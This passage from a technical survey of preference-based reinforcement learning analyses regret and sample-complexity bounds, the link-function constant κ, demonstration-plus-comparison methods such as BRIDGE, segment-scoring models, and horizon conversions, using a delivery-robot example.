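up to constants and logarithms. Xu and colleagues scale the rewards so that the best value is at most 1. For H = 10, S = 100, A = 4 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 4 million comparisons and 40 million steps. No algorithm can manage with fewer than about SA/ε² comparisons, or 40,000, so the factor H² may be avoidable.

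Their second algorithm doesn't use the simulator, so the robot must first reach each state. The algorithm sets an artificial reward for reaching the state and uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to learn how to get there. Once the robot has reached the state twice and tried a different action each time, the labeler compares the two partial trajectories.

### Fitting a reward to the answers

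Counting how often each policy wins leaves out what happened in the individual rounds. The trajectory shows, for example, when the risky route won because it happened to pay off. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2023), in *Dueling RL*, use this information by fitting a reward to the trajectories. They describe each trajectory by d known features, such as the number of parcels delivered, the number of scratches and the minutes of delay. The trajectory's score is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights. A feature such as whether the robot visited every floor can depend on the whole trajectory, so the best policy may have to be history-dependent.

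The algorithm first assumes that it knows the transition probabilities and can calculate each policy's average features. Each round then has four steps.

1. It finds the weights under which the labeler's answers so far are most likely. This is logistic regression on the differences between the two trajectories' features.
2. It works out how uncertain these weights are. If one feature has differed by 1 in m comparisons while the others stayed equal, the uncertainty about its weight is proportional to 1/√m.
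3. It discards every policy that some other policy clearly beats, even after allowing for the uncertainty. With high probability, the best policy remains.
4. From the remaining policies, it picks the two whose difference in features is the most uncertain, runs them and asks the labeler to compare the trajectories.

It may seem wasteful to pick the most uncertain pair instead of the most promising policies. But if the best policy's lead over another remaining policy were larger than about twice the uncertainty, step 3 would have discarded the weaker one. No pair is more uncertain than the pair on show, so the loss in a round is at most proportional to the uncertainty that the round's comparison helps to reduce. An expensive round is therefore always an informative one. The squares of these uncertainties add up to at most about 2d·log T over all rounds, so the uncertainties themselves add up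 to at most about √(2dT·log T). Multiplying by the width of the confidence set, which is of order κ√d, gives

regret of order κ·d·√T,

up to logarithms and the sizes of the features and weights. The number of states does not appear because the transition probabilities are known. The horizon enters through the features, since a count such as parcels delivered can grow in proportion to H. For unknown transition probabilities, Pacchiano and colleagues state a bound of order (√d + H² + S)·√(dT) + √(SATH). Their abstract leaves out the factor κ in both cases, although the theorem for known transitions contains it.

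The algorithm is hard to run because step 4 searches over pairs of policies, and there are far too many to go through. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) point out in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of maximisation is computationally intractable even when the states and actions fit in a table.

### The constant κ

The factor κ is the inverse of the link function's smallest slope over all score differences that can occur, so it equals 1/α in the notation of the previous section. For the logistic link and a largest possible difference D,

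κ = e^D + 2 + e^(−D).

This is about 5 for D = 1, 150 for D = 5 and 22,000 for D = 10. If the robot can earn up to 1 per step and the labeler judges the full difference in total reward, then D = H, and κ grows exponentially with the horizon. A regret bound can therefore scale as √T and still be useless for 20-step episodes, where κ is about 485 million.

As with comparisons of actions, this happens because a labeler who almost never errs reveals little about the size of a difference. Some dependence on the slope is unavoidable. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the link's slope has no lower limit, as with a perfect labeler, or if the learner does not know the link.

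In a small example, a full delivery earns 1, a breakdown earns 0, and a partial delivery earns an unknown reward of either 0.6 or 0.8. The risky route ends in a full delivery 70% of the time and otherwise in a breakdown, while the safe route always ends in a partial delivery. The risky route is better if a partial delivery earns 0.6, and the safe one is better if it earns 0.8. A perfect labeler ranks the three outcomes in the same order in both cases. A labeler with errors might prefer full to partial deliveries in 60% of cases, partial deliveries to breakdowns in 70%, and full deliveries to breakdowns in 75%. These frequencies fit a reward of 0.6 under one increasing link function and 0.8 under another, so neither labeler's comparisons determine which route is better if the link function is unknown.

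This does not prove that every task must incur a factor as large as κ. If some trajectories have totals of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, the learner can measure ten differences of 1, where the link is steep, and add them up to get the difference of 10. The bounds don't account for this because they apply the worst slope everywhere.

### Using ordinary reinforcement learning as a component

Wang and colleagues also showed how to adapt existing algorithms that observe rewards so that they learn from comparisons instead. They place an interface between the algorithm and the labeler. The interface keeps a list of plausible reward functions and one fixed reference trajectory, which a random policy produced at the start. Whenever the algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory, the interface computes how much better the trajectory is than the reference under each plausible function. If the results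 are all nearly the same, the interface returns that number without querying the labeler. Otherwise, the labeler compares the two trajectories many times, and the interface converts the share of comparisons won by the new trajectory into a difference in reward. It then removes the functions that do not fit this difference.

The algorithm needs exactly as many episodes as it would with observed rewards, as long as it tolerates small errors in them. If it tolerates errors up to g, the number of answers is of order

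κ²·dim²/g²,

where dim is the eluder dimension of the class of reward functions. The same interface works for comparisons of single steps, and Wang and colleagues give the numbers for a task with a table of states: H³SA/ε² episodes and κ²H²S²A²/ε² answers. With 20 states, 4 actions, H = 10 and a permitted gap of 1 out of 10, this comes to 80,000 episodes. Rewards for single steps differ by at most 1, so κ² is about 26 and the labeler has to give about 17 million answers. If the largest difference were 10, as it can be with whole trajectories, κ² alone would be about 485 million.

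The answer to the title's question therefore depends on whether we count the robot's driving or the labeler's work. Learning from preferences requires no additional driving, but the labeler's work may be the larger burden. Asking about every trajectory would add to that burden, because the number of answers would then grow with the number of episodes the algorithm needs.

### Later attempts to reduce the cost

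Schlaginhaufen and colleagues replace the intractable search with random sampling. They also fit weights to the answers, but then add random noise to them, with more noise in directions that the comparisons have hardly tested. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm finds a good policy for the noisy reward, and the labeler compares one of its trajectories with one from the previous policy. Now and then the noise makes an untested policy look attractive, and the robot tries it. They prove their results for discounted tasks and say that these extend directly to a finite horizon. The regret is of order

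√(κ·d³·T).

A variant that only has to output a good policy at the end needs about κd³/ε² comparisons. According to the paper, the interface of Wang and colleagues needs κ²d³/ε² in the same setting. However, random sampling increases the regret by an additional factor of √d. The table gives the number of rounds after which each regret bound guarantees an average gap of at most 10% of the largest difference D, for d = 10 and ignoring constants and logarithms.

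| D | κ | Bound κd√T | Bound √(κd³T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 260,000 | 510,000 |
| 5 | 150 | 9 million | 600,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 22 million |
| 20 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ |

The older bound is better when the rewards have a small range. The newer bound is much better for larger ranges, but it still grows exponentially with the range. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues mention a 2022 algorithm by Chen and colleagues whose bound has no κ because the algorithm assumes a linear link. With a linear link, the probability that the labeler prefers one trajectory changes at a constant rate with the difference in reward, so large differences are no harder to measure than small ones.

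A second algorithm by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues sends questions to the labeler in batches instead of after every round. It collects pairs of trajectories until they contain substantially more information than before, then sends the labeler the most informative pairs. The number of batches grows only with d·log T. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, with a program as the labeler, this version performed best of the three they tried and used far fewer comparisons than the others. All three came close to the results of reinforcement learning with the true reward.

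Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, generalise the kind of task instead of reducing κ. They drop the short list of features and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are smooth functions of the state and action, so that similar situations have similar consequences. A number b above 1 measures the smoothness relative to the number of coordinates. For large T, their regret bound is of order

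κ·H^2.5·T^(1 − (b−1)²/(2b(b+1))).

For b = 3 the exponent is 5/6, so making the average gap ten times smaller takes a million times as many rounds. As b approaches 1, the exponent approaches 1, at which point the bound no longer guarantees that the average gap shrinks. The bound also still includes the full factor κ. The advantages are that the method applies to a much wider class of tasks and its computing time grows only polynomially with the number of rounds.

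Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, only try to find a good final policy, so they do not count losses during learning. Their algorithm starts with a set of old comparisons and keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and transition probabilities. In every round it draws two samples from this distribution, finds the best policy for each and has a rater compare one trajectory from each policy. They model the rater's competence with one parameter for how consistently the rater chooses the better trajectory and another for how well the rater knows the true reward weights.

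The bound depends on the quality of the old comparisons. Suppose they are good enough to find a policy with a gap of at most ε, except with probability q. If ε is small, the bound on the final gap after T rounds shrinks roughly like √(q/T). For 20 states, 4 actions, H = 10, ε = 1 and a million rounds, the formula gives 1.3 out of 10 if q is 0.1 and 0.4 if q is 0.01. κ does not appear in the formula, but a flat link could still worsen the bound through q and ε, because the old comparisons would then carry less information. The result is also Bayesian, so it depends on the prior distribution and is weaker than a bound that holds for every possible reward.

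### Learning only from old comparisons

Sometimes the learner has only a fixed set of comparisons. If all the trajectories in it use the ramp, the learner can't tell from the data how good the lift is. A learner that simply maximises the fitted reward may choose the lift because its estimated reward happens to be far too high.

The usual remedy is pessimism. For each policy, the learner calculates the lead over a fixed reference policy under the least favourable plausible weights, and it picks the policy for which this worst case is best. The guarantee follows in a few lines. The true weights are plausible, so the chosen policy's true lead is at least its worst case. This in turn is at least the worst case of any other policy π, because the learner chose the maximum. And the worst case of π lies below its true lead by at most twice the uncertainty u(π) about that lead. Therefore

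value of π − value of the chosen policy ≤ 2·u(π).

The bound depends only on the uncertainty about the comparator π, so the data do not have to cover every policy. If 10,000 comparisons tested the features that distinguish π from the reference, u(π) is about ten times smaller than if 100 did. If no comparison tested them, the bound gives no useful guarantee for π, however large the dataset is. Zhan and colleagues, among others, analysed learning from fixed comparisons in 2023. Wang and colleagues note that this line of work assumes data with good coverage. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues object that this assumption only moves the problem of exploration to whoever collects the data.

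### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

Demonstrations are one source of such coverage, since they show where a competent driver goes. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) combines demonstrations with new comparisons in an algorithm called BRIDGE.

BRIDGE fits a clone to n demonstrations by minimizing log loss, as in the analysis by Foster and colleagues, and estimates the transition probabilities by counting. It then keeps only the policies whose distribution over trajectories is close to the clone's in Hellinger distance, which Macuglia and colleagues scale to have a maximum of 1. For two deterministic policies with the same transition probabilities, the squared distance is the probability that an episode reaches a state where they disagree.

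The expert's policy is in this set with probability at least 1 − δ if the radius is

c₁/√n + (c₂/√n)·(1 + √(H·(1 + 2c₁/(p·√n)))),

with c₁ = √(4S·log(2A/δ)) and c₂ = √(4S²A·log(2nH/δ)). S is the number of states, here not counted separately for each step. The number p is the smallest probability with which the expert reaches any state-action pair at a given step, leaving out the pairs it never reaches. With enough data the radius is proportional to √(H/n), apart from logarithms, so keeping it constant takes a number of demonstrations proportional to H.

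A longer horizon can also make p much smaller. If the lift fails to open with probability 0.2 and the expert keeps calling it, the probability that the robot is still in the lobby is 0.008 after three attempts and about 10⁻⁷ after ten. Macuglia and colleagues call the requirement that p be positive mild, and it always holds in a finite task, but the size of p also matters.

The constants are large. For 20 states, 4 actions, H = 10, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, the radius after 1,000 demonstrations is about 335. Two policies can be at most 1 apart, so the set still contains every policy. The radius falls below 1 only after more than five million demonstrations.

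In the second stage, BRIDGE follows the four steps of Pacchiano and colleagues but considers only policies in the set. It also adds a bonus for trajectories through states where its estimate of the transition probabilities is poor. Old and new trajectories both count towards this estimate. The main theorem bounds the regret, up to constants and logarithms, by

√T·√(log(1 + T/n)) + √T/√(n·p).

The first term comes from having to learn the reward. Policies in a small set have similar features, so the squared difference in each comparison is at most of order 1/n, and the sum over T comparisons is at most of order T/n. The second term comes from having to learn the transition probabilities.

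| n, with T = 1,000 and p = 0.01 | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 1 |

A hundred times as many demonstrations thus reduce the bound by a factor of about nine. These figures omit the factors for the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon, which made the radius so large above. They also omit κ, which is not in the theorem but appears in the appendix version for known transition probabilities.

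The claim in that appendix that, with known transition probabilities, the regret grows only logarithmically with T, or even stays constant if n is large enough, does not follow. The last line of the proof omits a factor of √T that the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality introduces. With the factor restored, the result agrees with the first term of the main theorem.

If the expert is deterministic and optimal, Foster and colleagues' result limits the loss from plain cloning to order 1/n per episode, or T/n over T episodes, without any preference queries. The first term of BRIDGE's bound is larger, at about T/√n, when T is much smaller than n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, BRIDGE has the better guarantee only when T exceeds n². Both results are upper bounds, so BRIDGE may still do better in practice.

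### BRIDGE in experiments

Macuglia and colleagues compared BRIDGE with the clone alone and with the method of Pacchiano and colleagues in four tasks, and BRIDGE had the lowest cumulative regret in all of them. Two were small tabular tasks, one with 5 states and 4 actions (8 steps per episode, 2 demonstrations) and the other a 4-by-4 grid (10 steps, 10 demonstrations). The other two used simulated robots, an arm with two joints (50 steps, 20 demonstrations) and a four-legged walker (100 steps, 30 demonstrations).

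In the grid, they also measured what percentage of the candidate policies remained after the first stage. In some runs, they replaced a share of the expert's actions with random ones.

| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 40 | 58.5 | 80.4 | 95.3 |
| 80 | 28.9 | 66.3 | 92.0 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 65.6 | 95.4 |

The set shrinks quickly when the demonstrations are clean, but if 20% of the actions are random, even 1,000 demonstrations exclude almost nothing from it, so the learner relies almost entirely on comparisons.

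The experiments support the idea of the algorithm more than the theorem. For the grid with 1,000 demonstrations, the theorem's radius is above 20 for all δ and p, so it would exclude no policy. The experiment must therefore have used a much smaller radius, for which there is no proof that the set contains the expert. For the two robots, Macuglia and colleagues created the candidates by adding small or large random changes to the clone and measured distances between average features instead of Hellinger distances. The labeler there was a program that always chose the trajectory with the higher reward. The theorem does not cover such a labeler because its κ is infinite.

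In further tests with the robot arm, BRIDGE's performance depended heavily on the radius and features the designer chose. With a large radius, it performed about as well as the method without demonstrations, and with a very small one it excluded all the good policies and could not recover. Features close to the true reward made learning much easier. Averages of states and actions could not represent the penalty for harsh movements, because that penalty depends on a squared term.

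### A demonstrator who is not optimal

The theorem measures regret against the best policy and assumes this policy produced the demonstrations. The caretaker from the previous section violates this assumption, because he drives slowly on all 50 steps and earns 25 instead of 30. A policy that drives at normal speed acts differently from him in every episode, so its distance from a perfect clone is 1. BRIDGE excludes this policy once the radius falls below 1.

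From then on, the labeler never sees a round at normal speed, so cannot say that it is better. The robot scores 5 points less than the best policy in every episode, so its regret is 5,000 after 1,000 rounds and grows in proportion to T. More demonstrations make this worse because they shrink the set around the wrong policy. Random errors are less harmful in this respect because they keep the set large, as the table shows.

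The set can exclude even a small improvement. A policy that drives at normal speed on one of the 50 steps still disagrees with the caretaker in every episode, so it also has distance 1. With a radius of 0.2 around an accurate clone, the set contains only deterministic policies that differ from the clone in at most 4% of episodes, so they can improve on its value by at most 4% of the highest possible total reward. Comparisons can then correct the robot's behaviour in a side room that the demonstrations rarely covered, but not a habit that the caretaker shows every day.

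If the set contains the caretaker's policy, BRIDGE still has a weaker guarantee, that the value of its policy will approach or exceed the demonstrator's. This is because the argument for the second stage also works with the best policy in the set as the comparator, and that policy is at least as good as the caretaker's. To approach the value of the best policy overall, the designer has to choose a radius large enough to include it, which requires some idea of how far the demonstrator is from optimal. For the habit of driving slowly, the radius would have to be 1, and the demonstrations would no longer narrow the search at all.

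## Comparisons of short segments in a longer task

The guarantees in the previous section require complete trajectories, but if a robot never stops working, a labeler can compare only segments of its run. A policy's value also depends on what happens after the segment, so whether and how the labeler accounts for this future affects what can be inferred about value from the comparisons.

### Three scores

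Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three scores that a labeler might use for a segment of m steps from state s_0 to state s_m:

- The partial return is the sum of the rewards in the segment, Σ r(s_t, a_t). Christiano and colleagues assumed this score.
- The cumulative advantage is Σ [Q\*(s_t, a_t) − V\*(s_t)], where Q\* and V\* are the value functions of the best policy. It is 0 if every action is optimal and negative otherwise. Its negative is the segment's regret, which is not the same as the regret over T episodes.
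- The bootstrapped return is Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_m), the partial return plus the labeler's own estimate of the value of the last state. This estimate may be wrong.

In each case, the link function turns the difference between two scores into a probability.

Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. Segment A takes one step to the left edge of a grid, and segment B takes two steps towards the treasure. Each step carries a small penalty. A labeler will prefer B if they think the left edge is a dead end, but A if they think the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

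Suppose the grid is a row of seven cells, with the robot in cell 2 and the treasure in cell 7. Each step subtracts 1 from the return, and reaching the treasure adds 10 and ends the task. Cells 1, 2 and 4 then have values of 4, 5 and 7. If the row wrapped around, the values would be 9, 8 and 7.

| Score | A, dead end | B, dead end | A, wraps around | B, wraps around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
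| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Bootstrapped return | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

With the logistic link, a labeler who uses partial return chooses A with probability 0.73, whatever she believes about the edge. If she uses either of the other scores, she chooses B with probability 0.88 if she expects a dead end and A with probability 0.95 if she expects the row to wrap around.

The cumulative advantage and the bootstrapped return yield the same differences here because both segments start in the same cell and the transitions are deterministic. The advantages then add up to the partial return plus V(last state) − V(first state). If the segments start in different states, only the cumulative advantage adjusts for a difficult start. The two scores also differ when transitions are random. For example, if calling the lift is the best action but the lift jams, the cumulative advantage is still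 0, while the bootstrapped return falls.

### Which score people use

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested two of these scores, partial return and cumulative advantage, on people. Their subjects learned a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid, earning 50 dollars at its destination and losing 50 if it hits a sheep. Excluding people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 comparisons from 50 subjects. The average log loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for cumulative advantage, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 0.54 and 0.57 for the subjects' actual answers. Cumulative advantage fits better, but neither score predicts individual answers well.

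A program trained on all the answers learned a near-optimal policy under either assumption. When trained on small portions of them, it succeeded more often if it assumed cumulative advantage. The game had no random transitions, so the experiment could not show whether people judge decisions or outcomes.

The score also depends on how the experimenter asks. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) brought people's answers close to either partial return or regret by training them or by showing them the calculated scores. Rewording the question helped only in some cases. In a follow-up experiment, the training for one of the two scores did not carry over to a new game, possibly because the task was too tiring. They left bootstrapped return to future work, so the case for it is so far mainly theoretical. Researchers also continue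 to propose other scores, such as the one in *SP3O* (2026), which lies between partial return and regret and includes a version of the Q-function.

### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy assumed two axioms and worked out when comparisons of segments determine a person's ranking of endless futures. A future here is a probability distribution over infinite trajectories.

1. Some reward function expresses the person's preferences between endless futures. She prefers the future with the higher average reward or, if the averages are equal, the one with the higher relative value.
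2. The person imagines some policy and some transition probabilities for the time after a segment. She prefers one segment to another exactly when she prefers the first followed by this imagined future to the second followed by it. In the imagined future, the long-run frequency of each state does not depend on where the segment ended.

The imagined policy and probabilities may be completely wrong. The Alignment Theorem has two parts. First, some reward function r and value function V express the person's preferences between segments through the bootstrapped return. Second, whenever r and V do this, r also ranks endless futures as the person does.

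For the first part, let J be the average reward in the imagined future and v its relative value function. The total by which a segment and its future exceed this average is

Σ [r(s_t, a_t) − J] + v(s_m).

By the second axiom, J is the same after every segment, so the person prefers the segment with the larger total. This total is a bootstrapped return with r − J as the reward and v as the value function.

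The second part requires a proof that no substantially different reward fits the same preferences. If two segments end in the same state, V cancels and only the rewards matter. Comparing long segments then determines the size of each reward, even if the labeler never errs. In the previous section, a perfect labeler's ranking of a full delivery (reward 1), a partial delivery and a breakdown (reward 0) did not show whether the partial delivery earned 0.6 or 0.8. But ten partial deliveries earn 6 or 8, while seven full deliveries and three breakdowns earn 7, so the labeler's preference between these two segments shows which value is correct. Comparisons with other mixtures can determine the reward to any precision. Any two reward functions that fit all comparisons therefore differ only by a positive factor and an added constant, and neither affects the ranking of endless futures.

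The labeler's beliefs enter only through the value function v and the constant J, so false beliefs can distort only those two terms. Suppose the labeler wrongly thinks the row of cells wraps around. The learner attributes her liking for cell 1 to a high V there and still finds that every step carries the same penalty. It can then discard V and plan with r and its own knowledge of the grid.

This result assumes unlimited data. The proof also uses comparisons of arbitrarily long segments, including sequences of states that the environment may not allow, such as a robot staying in the same doorway while it keeps driving forward. Marklund and Van Roy point out that short segments can be enough if the labeler's errors follow the logistic link, because one can then also infer the size of a difference from how often the labeler errs.

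### Segments with lasting consequences

The last condition in the second axiom implies that a segment has only a temporary influence on the future. Suppose instead that segments can end in either of two buildings that the robot can never leave, and that it earns 0.2 per step forever in the first and nothing in the second. A person who cares first about the long-run average prefers every segment that ends in the first building, even if a segment that ends in the second contains a million rewards. V would have to be more than a million higher in the first building, and the same argument applies to any larger number, so no finite value function can represent this preference.

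The condition concerns the person's beliefs rather than the actual building. If she expects somebody to carry the robot back out, the theorem may still apply. But if she thinks a fall down the stairs would end the robot's work forever, while other segments lead to continued deliveries, the theorem does not apply. It therefore does not cover many comparisons in which one segment contains irreversible damage, which may be where a correct reward matters most.

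The second axiom can also exclude a labeler who uses partial return and ignores the future. Marklund and Van Roy add a fictitious state with no rewards to cover this case, and the labeler imagines that the future always leads there. The theorem then covers partial return as the special case V = 0.

### Recovering the reward in simulations

Marklund and Van Roy tested the idea with two simulated people and a robot on a 5-by-5 grid. Both people wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, so the true reward was 1 in that corner and 0 elsewhere. One believed the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, and so also placed a high value on the other corners. Each compared random segments of length 3 according to the bootstrapped return and the logistic link. The learner fitted one reward and one value for each cell, 50 numbers in total.

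The learner recovered the same reward from both people's answers, and in each case needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the root-mean-square error of the rewards to 0.1. When Marklund and Van Roy multiplied the value function by 2, 4 or 8, learning became much slower, probably because large differences in value make the answers nearly certain and hide the small differences in reward. Comparing only segments that end in the same state mostly solved this problem, because the values then cancel.

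These simulated people followed exactly the model the learner fitted, so the results do not show how well the method works with real labelers. The root-mean-square error gives only a rough idea of the value gap. If every learned reward is within ε of the true one, each policy's average reward is off by at most ε, and the policy that looks best is worse than the best one by at most 2ε per step. But a root-mean-square error of 0.1 over 25 cells allows an error of 0.5 in a single cell.

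### Adding a constant to every reward

The Alignment Theorem leaves a constant c in the reward undetermined, just as comparisons of equally long segments by partial return do. Whether c matters depends on the horizon.

| Task | Change in a policy's value | Can the ranking of policies change? |
|---|---|---|
| Episode of fixed length H | cH | No |
| Endless, discounted | c/(1−γ) | No |
| Endless, average reward | c | No |
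| Episode whose length depends on the policy | c times the expected number of steps | Yes |

In the first three rows the change is the same for every policy, so value gaps do not change either. In the last row, a value gap can even change its sign. Suppose each step to a customer costs 1, and someone adds 2 to every reward:

- Direct route, 2 steps: total −2 before, +2 after.
- Detour, 10 steps: total −10 before, +10 after.

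The detour becomes the better route once c exceeds 1. Discounting reduces this effect but does not remove it, because the agent still collects c more times in a longer episode. Knox and colleagues found that learning by partial return performed catastrophically in grid tasks of this kind unless they corrected for the constant.

One remedy is to treat the end of the task as a state in which the robot stays forever and earns 0, and to show labelers segments that run past it. If the task ends after the first step of one three-step segment and does not end during another, adding c to the rewards before the end raises their scores by c and 3c, so the comparison carries information about c. The rewards after the end stay at 0. If c were added to them too, the task would be an ordinary endless one and the constant would be harmless.

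Some shifts that vary by state are also harmless, such as adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to each reward in an endless discounted task. Without discounting, these additions change an episode's total reward by Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). This is harmless if Φ is the same in every possible final state, but otherwise it may favour one ending over another. In an endless task, the additions leave the average reward per step unchanged, because the total difference stays bounded while the number of steps grows without limit.

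### Advantages mistaken for rewards

Most programs that learn from comparisons assume that labelers judge segments by partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens if labelers use cumulative advantage instead. The program fits a number to each state-action pair so that the sums over segments explain the labelers' answers. The fitted numbers are then advantages, but the program treats them as rewards.

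If the advantages are exact, this mistake doesn't change which policies are optimal, even if the program uses the wrong discount factor. The best actions in each state have advantage 0 and all others have negative advantages, so the highest possible total is 0, and a policy achieves it only by always choosing a best action. With the right discount factor, every policy also has the same value gap under the mistaken reward as under the true one. This follows from the performance difference lemma, which shows that the expected sum of advantages along a policy's run equals the policy's value minus the best value.

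But the labeler's beliefs have to be correct. If she thinks the row of cells wraps around, she may judge that moving left from cell 1 has advantage 0. In the real grid, the robot hits the wall, stays in cell 1 and can repeat the move forever for a total of 0. Going right to the treasure would total −5, so the robot stays at the wall. Marklund and Van Roy conclude that learning with any of the three scores can fail when a labeler bases advantages on false beliefs.

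Estimated advantages also contain errors. Knox and colleagues compared two ways of using them: choosing the action with the highest estimate in each state, and treating the estimates as rewards and planning ahead. The two methods agree if the highest estimate in every state is 0. Otherwise, the planner's behavior depends on loops, which are segments that return to the state where they began. If the estimates along one loop have a positive sum, a planner without discounting repeats it forever and never finishes the task. If every loop has a negative sum, the planner tries to end the task, even when the best policy would continue forever.

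To test this explanation, Knox and colleagues generated 90 grids of at most ten cells. In 60 of them, the best policy eventually ended the episode, and in the other 30 it continued forever. A program that used cumulative advantage labelled 10, 100 or 1,000 pairs of segments, each one or two steps long, with or without random errors. This gave 1,080 runs. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those, the better method was the one expected from the loops. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal. In the remaining 1,005 runs, treating advantages as rewards made no difference to performance, though both methods could still have performed poorly.

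In 30 larger grids, Knox and colleagues also included steps after the end of the episode in the segments. This moved the highest estimate in each state closer to 0 and greatly improved planning with the estimates, which performed poorly without the extra steps. Although it is a mistake to treat the estimated advantages as rewards, a standard learning algorithm found good policies faster with them than with the true reward. An advantage already includes the long-term consequences of an action, so the algorithm doesn't have to compute them.

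### Values mistaken for rewards

Fitting a partial-return model to choices that people make by bootstrapped return can give much worse results. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) considers comparisons of single steps from the same state to different next states. If these comparisons connect all states and the learner assigns one reward to each state, the learned reward equals the person's value function plus a constant.

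We can translate their three-state example into a delivery task. The robot waits at the depot, where a parcel arrives with probability 1/15 per step. It takes the parcel to the customer's door for a reward of −1, hands it over for a reward of 20 and returns to waiting. One round takes 17 steps on average and gives a total reward of 19, or about 1.1 per step. The robot can also stay at the door, for a reward of −1 per step.

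Relative to waiting, being at the door has a value of 16.8 and handing over the parcel has a value of 18.9. If the learner treats these values as rewards, standing at the door forever earns 16.8 per step, while making deliveries earns only 2.1. The robot therefore stays at the door, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible. Advantages avoid this problem because they reward the robot for getting closer to a delivery, not for staying close.

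Longer segments give the learner a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone. Marklund and colleagues proved that even a small fixed share of value leads to the worst policy in this example if the final reward is large enough and the robot can reach it rarely enough. They have not proved a similar result for tasks in general, but they point to a program trained with a learned reward in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The program had to use a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

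## Converting guarantees between finite and infinite horizons

Most guarantees for hidden rewards assume episodes of a known length, but a delivery robot may work indefinitely. We can often convert one kind of task into the other, apply an existing theorem, and account for the error the conversion introduces. As before, the hidden reward per step lies between 0 and 1.

### Cutting off a discounted task

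Suppose we count only the first H steps of an endless run. The later rewards have weights γ^H, γ^(H+1) and so on, which add up to γ^H/(1−γ), so no policy's value falls by more than this amount. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.1, γ^H must not exceed 0.001, so H must be at least 688, almost seven times the effective horizon of 100. Each halving of the tolerance adds only 69 steps.

If a policy's value is within g of the best in the task cut off after H steps, it is within g + γ^H/(1−γ) of the best in the infinite-horizon task. The term γ^H/(1−γ) is added only once because rewards are never negative. After step H, the best policy can gain at most that much, and the learned policy cannot lose any value.

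The cut also affects comparisons. It lowers each trajectory's score by between 0 and γ^H/(1−γ), so the difference between two scores changes by at most that much. The logistic function's steepest slope is ¼, so a Bradley-Terry probability changes by at most a quarter of that bound, here about 0.025. More data will not remove this bias. After 400 answers about the same pair, the standard error is also about 0.025, and with more answers the bias may be larger than the standard error. If a perfect labeler sees two trajectories whose true scores differ by less than 0.1, the cut can reverse her answer. The bias disappears if the labeler judges only the H steps she sees and discounts them correctly.

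Finite-horizon formulas can give needlessly large values when applied to the shortened task. For tasks with a table of states and observed rewards, Steier gives the lowest achievable number of episodes as SAH³/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Using H = 688 instead of 100 multiplies this number by 326. For tasks with linear features, a bound in the same survey grows like H⁴, so the same change multiplies it by about 2,200. Both formulas allow for total rewards of up to 688, although the discounted total can never exceed 100.

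Cloning fares better. Over an endless run, a clone with a constant error rate will eventually disagree with the expert, which made the analysis by Foster and colleagues unusable. After the cut, only disagreements in the first H steps matter. Suppose the expert and all candidate policies in Π are deterministic and stationary, and each of n demonstrations records H steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, a clone that fits them all disagrees with the expert within H steps in at most a share log(|Π|/δ)/n of runs. Each of these runs costs at most 1/(1−γ), and every other run costs at most the tail. Therefore

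value gap ≤ (1/(1−γ)) · (log(|Π|/δ)/n + γ^H).

For 20 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, about 3,400 demonstrations of 688 steps each guarantee a gap of at most 1 out of 100. If the policy class allowed a separate rule for each step, log|Π| would be 688 times as large, and the same guarantee would need about 2.1 million demonstrations.

### A stationary policy from a finite task

The best policy for the shortened task generally has a different rule for each step. The robot could follow these rules for 688 steps and then act arbitrarily. This would satisfy the guarantee, but it is a poor plan for a robot that works for years. Using the first rule at every step gives a stationary policy. The first rule is the right one to repeat because it takes into account H further steps, rather than only one like the last rule.

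The performance difference lemma gives the cost. The cut lowers the Q-values of the best policy by at most γ^H/(1−γ) and never raises them. An action can therefore appear to be the best only if its true Q-value is within γ^H/(1−γ) of the best one. The first rule loses at most this much per step, and the discounted weights of the steps add up to 1/(1−γ), so

value gap ≤ γ^H/(1−γ)².

For γ = 0.99 and H = 688, this bound is about 10. Reducing it to 0.1 requires H = 1,146.

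### Comparing batches of trajectories

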